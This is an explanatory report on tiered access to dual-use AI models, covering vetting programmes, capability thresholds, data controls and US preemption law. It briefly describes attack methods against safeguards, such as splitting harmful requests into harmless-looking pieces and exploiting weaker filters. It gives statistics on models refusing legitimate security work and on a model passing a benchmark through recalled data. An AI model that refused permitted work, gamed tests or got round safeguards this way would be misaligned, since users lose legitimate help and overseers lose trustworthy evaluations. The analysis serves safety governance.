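# Tiered access to dual-use AI models and the preemption of state and local rules

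## What access tiers and preemption are

Tiered access means giving different users of an AI model different permissions, so that a vetted security researcher can get answers that the company withholds from an anonymous customer. Preemption is the US legal doctrine by which federal law displaces state and local laws. Both affect who decides what a powerful model will do for which users.

### One request from two senders

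Suppose a widely used piece of software has a published flaw. A hospital's security team asks a model for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to check that the repair on its own servers holds. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital can make the same request, word for word.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's models answered nearly this request. The flaw was in React Server Components, part of a toolkit for building websites. With default settings, GPT‑5.5 either had the chat flagged or declined to write the exploit, and offered harmless substitutes such as a scanner that checks which version of the software is running. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted, GPT‑5.5 wrote the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live website,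 GPT‑5.5 declined even for the vetted user. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for a smaller group that includes people hired to attack their clients' systems, built the tool and tested it on a local server. OpenAI picked these examples, so they illustrate the design but don't measure how reliably it works. The levels differ far more in what they allow than in the model's skill. OpenAI says it trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security work and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT‑5.5.

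A dual-use capability is something a model can do that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, such as writing exploits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also applies the term "dual-use" to certain chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Some requests are not dual-use because they have hardly any legitimate purpose. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* puts writing ransomware in that group and classifies exploiting vulnerabilities as dual-use.

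An access tier is a level of permission that fixes which users may use which capabilities under which conditions. OpenAI's arrangement has three tiers. The developer assigns users to tiers through verification, which checks who the user is and whether the stated work is legitimate and authorized. In a staged release, the developer opens a model to successively larger groups as time passes or stated conditions are met. A regime can have fixed tiers and no staged release, or a staged release that ends with everyone having the same access.

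Rules about access also differ in whom they bind. A supply control governs who may be sold or given access to a model, much as a ban on selling alcohol to minors binds the shop. A use control governs what a person who already has access may do with it, as the law against drunk driving binds the drinker. Facial recognition has been subject to both. As Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, notes, Google restricted which customers could use a feature that recognizes celebrities, and a number of American cities forbade their police to use the technology at all. (Shevlane's own term "use controls" is wider and takes in the question of who gets access. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a legislature may want to regulate suppliers and leave users alone, or the reverse.)

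### Where a restriction can act

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for considering the user because, for a large grey zone of requests, the harm depends on who is asking and why, and the text carries no trustworthy evidence of either. A system that judges the text alone will therefore refuse some honest users (over-refusal) and answer some dishonest ones (under-refusal). Under-refusal is worse than it looks, because an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into a series of harmless-looking ones and combine the answers.

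A developer can intervene at several points between the model and the person:

- **The weights.** These are the numbers, also called parameters, that training produces and that make up the model. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from them, a technique called unlearning. Wybitul reports that the removal is hard to do without side effects and often only masks the knowledge. It also takes the knowledge away from the hospital as much as from the criminal.
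- **The model's trained behaviour.** Model-level refusal is a model's own trained tendency to decline a request. It can respond to context, but the context comes from the user, who can invent a hospital job.
- **The surrounding system.** System-level safeguards are filters and monitors around a model that block or flag requests and answers. A developer can alter them without retraining the model. They too read mostly what the user supplies, and because they have to run fast they are sometimes less capable than the model they watch, a gap that attackers exploit.
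- **The account.** Here the developer can check identity, cap the number of requests and cut somebody off. Verification at this point brings in facts from outside the conversation.

In practice, user vetting and filters work together. OpenAI's filters block fewer requests from vetted users because their accounts are marked as trusted, but the filters still block requests such as those for help stealing credentials.

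All of this assumes a hosted model, which stays on servers the developer controls and which users reach over the internet. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and most of the list no longer applies once they do. The user runs the model without an account and can leave out the filters. Trained refusals remain in the weights, but Shevlane points out that the user can retrain the model to remove them. The developer cannot stop recipients from sharing the file, or take it back if a danger is discovered later.

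Releasing only part of the software does not let a developer allow some uses and block others. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could either get no text from it or find substitute code online and get everything, including the offensive output. Engineers have proposed encrypting weights or making them stop working when someone retrains them, but Shevlane thinks such protection is difficult to achieve on a user's own machine.

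One control may remain over open-weight models, because many people who use them rent computing from a company that runs the model for them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, suggests that differential access may need technical infrastructure from these hosting companies too. This control would cover the companies' customers but not a group with its own hardware.

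### From GPT-2 to vetted access

Developers began by staging the release of model weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model of about 1.5 billion nine months after the first release. Each step made a larger model available to everyone, whereas a developer that hosts its model can give more people access to the same model over time.

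OpenAI used the interval to study misuse and gave four research institutions early access, in some cases under a legal agreement. It monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. This is only weak reassurance because, as the report concedes, state-backed groups do not plan their work on public forums. Meanwhile, students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that holding back the larger models could not stop a motivated actor once the method and a smaller model were public. The delay allowed time for study and adjustment but could not have provided lasting control.

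Shevlane used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model while preventing them from altering or copying it. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers from 2020. Users needed approval, and OpenAI sorted their purposes into generally safe (extracting keywords), disallowed (spam) and judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could watch for violations, block violators and change the rules later. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone could modify them. The approach depends on the weights staying on the developer's servers. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

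Shevlane acknowledged that structured access centralizes power in the developer. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that free distribution lets each user act freely but gives the public no say over how others act. If governments set the terms, someone must still decide which government has that authority.

The vetted-access programmes of 2026 apply tiered access to particular professions. OpenAI opened a pilot for security work on February 5 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). R&D World (2026) reports that from April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved partners and OpenAI restricted a life-sciences model over biosecurity concerns. That same month, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek released new open-weight models within about three weeks of one another.

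### How federal law displaces state law

American states can legislate without permission from Congress because they hold a general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power. The federal government has no such general power, but where valid federal law conflicts with state law, federal law prevails because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts preemption into types according to how a court finds that federal law overrides a state law.

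Express preemption is the simplest case, because it is written into the statute. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that the act displaced a set of California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

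Field preemption does not require an explicit preemption clause. A court infers it when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that no room remains for the states. The registration of foreign nationals is one such field. Arizona made it a state crime to break a federal rule on carrying registration papers, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down that provision even though it punished only what federal law already punished.

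Conflict preemption applies when a particular state law conflicts with federal law. The clearest case is when it is impossible to comply with both. If federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state, and the state rule would give way. A state law can also be preempted if it obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Federal safety rules once let carmakers choose among several devices for protecting passengers, to encourage a mix. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court held that a person could not sue under state law over the lack of a driver's airbag, because such a suit would in effect remove that choice.

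Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. Ceiling preemption forbids states to go beyond the federal rule, as the meat statute does. Floor preemption displaces only state rules weaker than the federal one. For instance, the federal statute on electronic money transfers leaves in place state laws that protect consumers better. If a federal rule required a developer to check a user's identity before a model writes exploits, and a state also required a criminal-record check, the state's extra requirement would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. A state rule identical to the federal one might survive even under a ceiling, because the Supreme Court has read two statutes with "in addition to, or different than" language to let states impose parallel duties and provide damages for violating them.

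Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Some protect whole categories of state law, some provide that obeying the federal rule does not excuse a company from liability under state law, and some preserve existing legal remedies. Courts can still find state law preempted despite a savings clause. The car safety statute in *Geier* had a clause preserving liability under common law, the body of law that judges develop through cases. The Court relied on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly bar the airbag suit, but still barred the suit as an obstacle. A sunset is a date on which a provision lapses. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, the proposed Great American AI Act would, for three years, displace state rules on developing models but not those on offering or using them.

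The power to preempt state and local rules belongs mainly to Congress. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court on the rule that a federal agency cannot preempt anything until Congress gives it authority, and adds that an executive order must have its own valid legal basis. Much of the effect of the Trump administration's order on a national AI framework therefore depends on the courts, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes the order's success as far from certain.

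States can also preempt the rules of their own cities. California's SB 53, which the Governor of California (2025) presented as filling a gap left by federal inaction, is a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. According to a summary published by CalMatters, it preempts city and county rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how those developers manage catastrophic risk. That wording does not cover older local rules or rules on other subjects. Federal savings clauses tend to be more favorable to cities. The Supreme Court has twice held that a clause protecting the laws of a "State" also protected local ordinances, because states govern partly through their localities.

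### Why hosted models bring the two together

A hosted model, unlike a slaughterhouse, is available in every state from the moment of release, through the same filters and account system. Use controls cause little trouble in that setting, since a city that forbids its police to use a model places no requirement on the developer. Supply controls are harder. If one state requires a developer to keep identity records on everyone who can obtain exploits and another forbids it to keep them, the developer must sort its users by state, and a hospital group with security staff in both states will have colleagues on different terms. Sorting is technically possible because accounts already carry permissions, but it costs money. A developer that prefers a single national system may apply the strictest state's rule to everyone, and that state's legislature would then be setting policy for people in other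 states who did not elect it.

That is the usual argument for national uniformity, and the usual replies also apply. States can try different policies and learn from them, their governments are closer to the people they regulate, and their courts compensate people for injuries that federal rulemakers did not foresee. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

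Preemption requires a federal law that displaces state or local law, so a conflict between two states' laws is not itself preemption. Some conflicts between federal and state law are easy to resolve. If a federal rule barred developers from providing exploit-writing to anyone who had not passed a federal check, and a state required them to provide it to every security professional it had licensed, no developer could obey both. The state could not defend its rule by arguing that developers were free to leave its market, because the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in a case about generic drugs.

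Whether federal law preempts a state that only adds restrictions is a closer question. The nearest precedent may be *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, in which Massachusetts had penalized companies doing business with Burma more heavily than federal sanctions did. The Court struck down the law even though the state shared the federal goal, partly because Congress had meant to apply a specific, limited amount of pressure. A federal tier that deliberately admits hospital defenders looks similar, and a state that shut them out might upset a balance Congress chose. But it would be unwise to design a regime around that inference. The Congressional Research Service reports that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, so far a minority, have called for the Court to abandon this branch of preemption doctrine. If Congress wants its tiers to bind the states, it would do better to write that into the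 statute.

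## Choosing which capabilities to restrict

A designer of access restrictions must first choose what they depend on. They can depend on how much computing went into a model, what the model can do in tests, what kind of request a user sends, or what data developers may train on. A model can be restricted under one of these criteria but not another.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that amount. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above the same threshold to report to the government,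 until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, and an inspector can check it without any tests on pathogens. But compute measures what goes into a model, and it is a poor guide to who should get which answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5, which is for general use, and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model, so a compute rule would apply equally to both. Such a rule also misses small models trained for a dangerous specialty. The 2023 order addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

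A compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. Engineers learn to get the same ability from less computing, so dangerous abilities appear below the threshold, while growing training budgets push ordinary models above it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats model size similarly, as an imperfect proxy that is still somewhat informative because much larger models are often more capable. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which developers have to run tests, but not for deciding which users get exploits.

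### Measured capability

A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability, which the developer compares with test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model before deploying it, and must also do so during development if the model is Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

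On September 1, 2026, GPT‑6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Staff set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, then took 12 more to adapt the attack to the public version, which had some protections that the tested build lacked. It broke the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside testing firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Irregular also reported that Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether these results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the cautious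 reading.

OpenAI already had vetted access for its High models. For Astra it kept that structure and tightened it:

- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, ahead of the wider group of vetted defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue.
- Individual members of Daybreak Blue must switch on stronger account security or fall back to standard access.
- For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use security work.
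- Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and paused work that did not meet the new controls.

GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, two cheaper models, stayed at High and got the same safeguards as the previous generation. The level therefore determines how strict the safeguards are, but OpenAI still has to sort requests and users within each level.

For biology, OpenAI's High level concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert pursuing a new one. Anthropic divides the risk from chemical and biological weapons similarly, with CB-1 covering help with making existing weapons and CB-2 covering novel ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 and deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same level, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. CB-2 has not yet led to any restriction, because Anthropic concluded that even Claude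 Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that this conclusion depends on human-intensive evaluations.

A capability threshold is closer than a compute threshold to what a designer cares about, but it only catches abilities that somebody thought to test. Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspects that memory helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from a later year and used it to get in. OpenAI built a replacement test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and retired two older tests that models had mastered.

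In biology, the difficulty is choosing a pass mark. In one proxy test for the Critical capability level, the model must predict which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. OpenAI set the mark at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, comfortably below it, but OpenAI calls the mark preliminary, and the task is less dangerous than the one it stands in for.

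Companies also change their definitions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now covers only those that could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet. A regulator that ties legal duties to a company's own threshold should specify which version of the text applies.

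### The type of request

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to decide which requests to answer. Wybitul's access-control framework is the fullest argument for basing that decision on verified identity. It focuses on grey-zone requests, whose text does not show whether the answer will do harm. A filter that reads only the text will therefore block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Credentials add facts about the user that are hard to fake, so Wybitul argues that developers should refuse grey-zone requests by default and answer users who hold the right credential.

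To build a tiered access system, experts break a hazardous activity into pieces of knowledge, such as how to obtain a pathogen, grow it and purify it. They rate each piece by how often people use it to cause harm, then decide which check, if any, each rating requires. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need an identity check, which costs under $2 per user, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer as the model writes it and looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the required credentials, the system can refuse and name the missing check, or log the exchange for review if the classification is uncertain.

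The claim that a request's text can't establish whether it is harmful is convincing for a single message but weaker for an account's whole history. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts to chain exploits together, a pattern that no single message can show. Some requests are also clearly harmful from their text alone, such as an order to attack a live system whose owner has not agreed.

There is good evidence that systems without user context refuse legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests on security tasks, Astra completed 2.4% of those that involved writing a demonstration exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorized mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Since the model was the same, safeguards accounted for nearly all the lost work. Training stricter refusals can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Astra handled dual-use biology prompts safely more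 often than GPT‑5.6 Sol did (0.970 against 0.911), but scored lower on not refusing harmless ones (0.978 against 0.989).

Tiered access is weakest where it infers intent from identity. An identity check shows who someone is, and a biosafety certificate shows their training and employer, but neither shows what they intend to do. The certificate also selects people with the skill to do serious damage. Wybitul claims only that the cheap checks deter misuse and leave an audit trail, which seems to be less than the framework's logic needs. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts of trusted users and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. Designers should judge verification by how much it changes the odds that a user is malicious.

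Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *p* be the share of askers who are malicious, *B* the benefit of answering an honest one, and *H* the harm of answering a malicious one. Suppose verification admits 90% of honest users and 5% of malicious ones. The net benefit per asker is then:

- answering everyone: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*
- answering verified users only: 0.9(1 − *p*)*B* − 0.05*pH*
- answering nobody: 0

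If one user in a thousand is malicious, the developer should answer everyone as long as *H* is less than about 105 times *B*. If *H* is between about 105 and 18,000 times *B*, it should answer only verified users, and above that it should answer nobody. The upper limit drops to about 4,500 if stolen accounts let a fifth of malicious users through, so the design should include account security. Nobody knows the real values, least of all for a pandemic, but the calculation shows why a regime needs a category closed to everyone, however good its vetting. It also shows why *H* should count only the harm the model adds beyond what an attacker could do using other sources.

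The framework also depends on sorting answers correctly. Wybitul considers three methods. A developer could train a separate model for each level of permission. This resists attack because each model lacks the knowledge its users aren't permitted to access, but it might require maintaining dozens of models. The developer could instead confine each hazardous topic to its own module and detect when that module activates, though this method so far exists only in theory. Adapting existing filters is the most practical of the three. Some hazardous knowledge may be impossible to divide into permission levels, because legitimate work requires all of it.

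Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen question would affect only 0.85% of queries, while one existing set of filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But almost the whole burden would fall on biologists and their students, some of them in countries that issue no suitable certificate. The estimate also doesn't apply to cybersecurity, where security work is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

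Wybitul also argues that if the developer requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, verification can only improve on today's over-refusals. Honest users gain an option they lacked, but the change preserves safety only if the check keeps attackers out, because anyone who gets past it receives an answer that nobody could get before.

Request categories need to be updated constantly because a question that got a vague answer from last year's model may get a usable protocol from this year's. OpenAI also has to retrain some of its filters for each new model.

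### Training data

A designer can also act earlier by restricting the data from which a model would learn the ability. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created pathogen data, with controls that accumulate from one level to the next.

| Level | Data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | None |
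| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, sicken, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure facility |
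| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, sicken more or evade immunity better than known strains | Screening in advance, inside a secure facility |

In the secure facilities, researchers bring their code to the data and take out only results that have passed a check.

The evidence that leaving out training data limits a model's abilities comes from two models. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on benchmarks about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which works on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, with a similar result. Some of the paper's authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions improved, including those about coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore works only while nobody else can get the data. If the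 data stay hard to get, the restriction holds even for open-weight models, whereas filters and account checks do not.

The proposal does nothing about data already in circulation. It also assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that becomes common, the upper levels would restrict the wrong data. The definitions also need work, because each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model some property, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticize in older research rules for leaving too much to local opinion. They propose an independent board to turn the levels into objective rules, with deadlines and a right of appeal.

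Outbreaks are a hard case because public health then depends on sharing data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, though data released that way can't be withdrawn. A University of Virginia academic discusses a parallel NTI framework for access to the models themselves in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), and worries that promotion committees reward open code and open weights, so a laboratory that manages access takes on running costs and earns little credit. Laboratories that manage access to data would probably face the same problem.

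Cybersecurity offers no obvious equivalent. A model learns to attack software largely from the public code and documentation that teach it to write software.

### Tiers for open-weight models

Most of these controls stop working once a developer publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models more or less openly depending on their demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model crossed a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other researchers could run and study the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

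The sandbox is tiered access in the full sense because the developer can close it. The restricted download is much weaker because one careless or dishonest recipient can make the model public permanently. Licence terms do little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use although the licence forbade it.

A voluntary scheme also binds only the developers who join it. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially risky for weapons development, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on aggregate benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily the more dangerous model, but the comparison does show that no common test decided either release. The most principled objection is that restricting access may be unfair, because if capabilities keep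 growing, some models may never qualify for open release and most of the world would go without them. Özcan and colleagues accept that this may be the safest course.

### Sorting six requests

Take a hosted model about as capable as Astra, and suppose the developer can vet both individuals and organizations.

| Request | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a published software flaw and how to install the repair | Open to all | Nearly every asker wants to fix something, and the facts are public |
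| Write a working exploit for that flaw, to test one's own servers | Verified users | Defenders need it, and so do criminals while many servers remain unrepaired |
| Break into a utility's live control system without the owner's consent | Closed to all | No credential makes up for the missing consent |
| Explain how antibodies recognize the surface of a virus | Open to all | Textbooks answer it, and students ask it constantly |
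| Find out why a respiratory virus grows poorly in a laboratory | Verified organizations | Vaccine research needs it, and the same advice removes an obstacle for an attacker |
| Suggest changes that would make a pandemic virus spread more easily | Closed to all | Few people have a legitimate need, and one misuse could kill millions |

The antibody question should not require a biosafety certificate, although Wybitul would ask for one. The case for the certificate is that an attacker can assemble a dangerous answer from many innocent ones. Watching for accounts that collect such pieces in a suspicious pattern is the better remedy, because restricting textbook immunology burdens thousands of students and an attacker can find the same material in a library.

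Refusing everyone help with the pandemic virus shuts out the few scientists who study transmissibility to prepare for a pandemic. A separate arrangement under their laboratories' existing supervision would serve them better than a general tier with thousands of members.

The exploit request has the least settled tier. If the model were much weaker, the request could be open to everyone, since the code would seldom work. It could also be opened to everyone once working exploits are public and most servers are patched, because restricting it would then mainly obstruct defenders. A request to run the exploit against ten thousand addresses belongs in the same tier as the attack on the utility, unless the user can show that every owner has agreed.

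## Vetting users and setting what each tier permits

A developer that allows some requests only from verified users has to decide what proof to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI both have vetting programs for security professionals and have published the terms, though Anthropic's are more detailed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers. It moved the members of Project Glasswing, its earlier scheme for securing critical software, into the top tier. All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and differ only in their safeguards.

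Some terms need explaining first. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, and a red team does so while imitating a real adversary. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. An API is an interface through which a program sends requests to a model, and an API key is the password that program uses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms as of early December:

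| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
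| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of a competent team that tests with permission | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | MFA, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant MFA, the same limit on keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All of those, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
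| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant MFA and forbids long-lived keys.

Defense Access requires little proof from applicants. Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Many defenders have no reason to apply, because the ordinary models already review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts.

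The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such an item must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Government red teams do not have to document a security programme.

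Most of this is evidence of competence. The confirmation about advance approval is the closest to evidence of purpose, and Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's word for it. Applicants also attest to their own security controls, although Anthropic's software enforces some of them. A workspace (a separately managed group of users) on Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organization in either upper tier exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

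Every tier blocks some requests, including those for extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that Red Team Access still blocks ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems.

Members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

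Approval covers work on a member's own code, products and systems. Serving customers requires a separate approval for each service or product, which takes about a week. In a managed service, the member's staff use Claude, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts constrained products for Defense Access only, and does not yet accept products that customers can prompt freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user can try to steer a model directly, but has far less to work with when they receive only a patch or an alert. The rule also prevents members from reselling open-ended access to people Anthropic has never checked.

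### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers above ordinary access, which *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced in August. When introduced, Daybreak Blue gave members the ordinary model without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests, because those safeguards were also blocking legitimate defensive work. Daybreak Red added GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer dual-use requests and to do better at specialized tasks such as finding unknown flaws.

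Since then, the effect of a tier has come to depend on the model as well. By November, OpenAI described the arrangement as follows:

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra, GPT‑6.2 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
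| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Daybreak Blue has no effect on Astra or the 6.1 and 6.2 models, so OpenAI's tests of Astra with Blue cover a combination that members could not yet use. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to these models. Until then, a security team that joins Blue and then moves to the newest model loses the permissions it applied for.

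Adults with a paid plan can apply for Blue as individuals if they prove their identity and register a physical security key. Only organizations can apply for Red. OpenAI also limits API requests for GPT‑6 Cyber to approved network addresses. Approved organizations have to turn Daybreak on for specific users or projects, so the rest of their work runs with standard safeguards. Members may not use Daybreak in anything that serves customers, and OpenAI refers companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme.

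### What the tests by tier measure

Anthropic tested its tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of 10 challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt when the model was used without special access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a baseline success rate of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 with no safeguards.

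On this test, system-level safeguards account for nearly all of the difference between the tiers. Without those safeguards, the model completed about two-thirds of the trials. Its own refusals can have stopped at most the remaining third, and some of those failures were probably due to a lack of skill.

OpenAI found a different pattern when it tested how often models respond to advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. Lifting the filters made almost no difference because Sol itself still declined. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, used with Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. In one of OpenAI's examples, the request was for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies in the Chrome browser. Sol refused with and without the filters, and so did GPT‑5.5‑Cyber,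 but GPT‑5.6‑Cyber answered. An account thief would want the same program, so OpenAI relies heavily on vetting at the Red tier.

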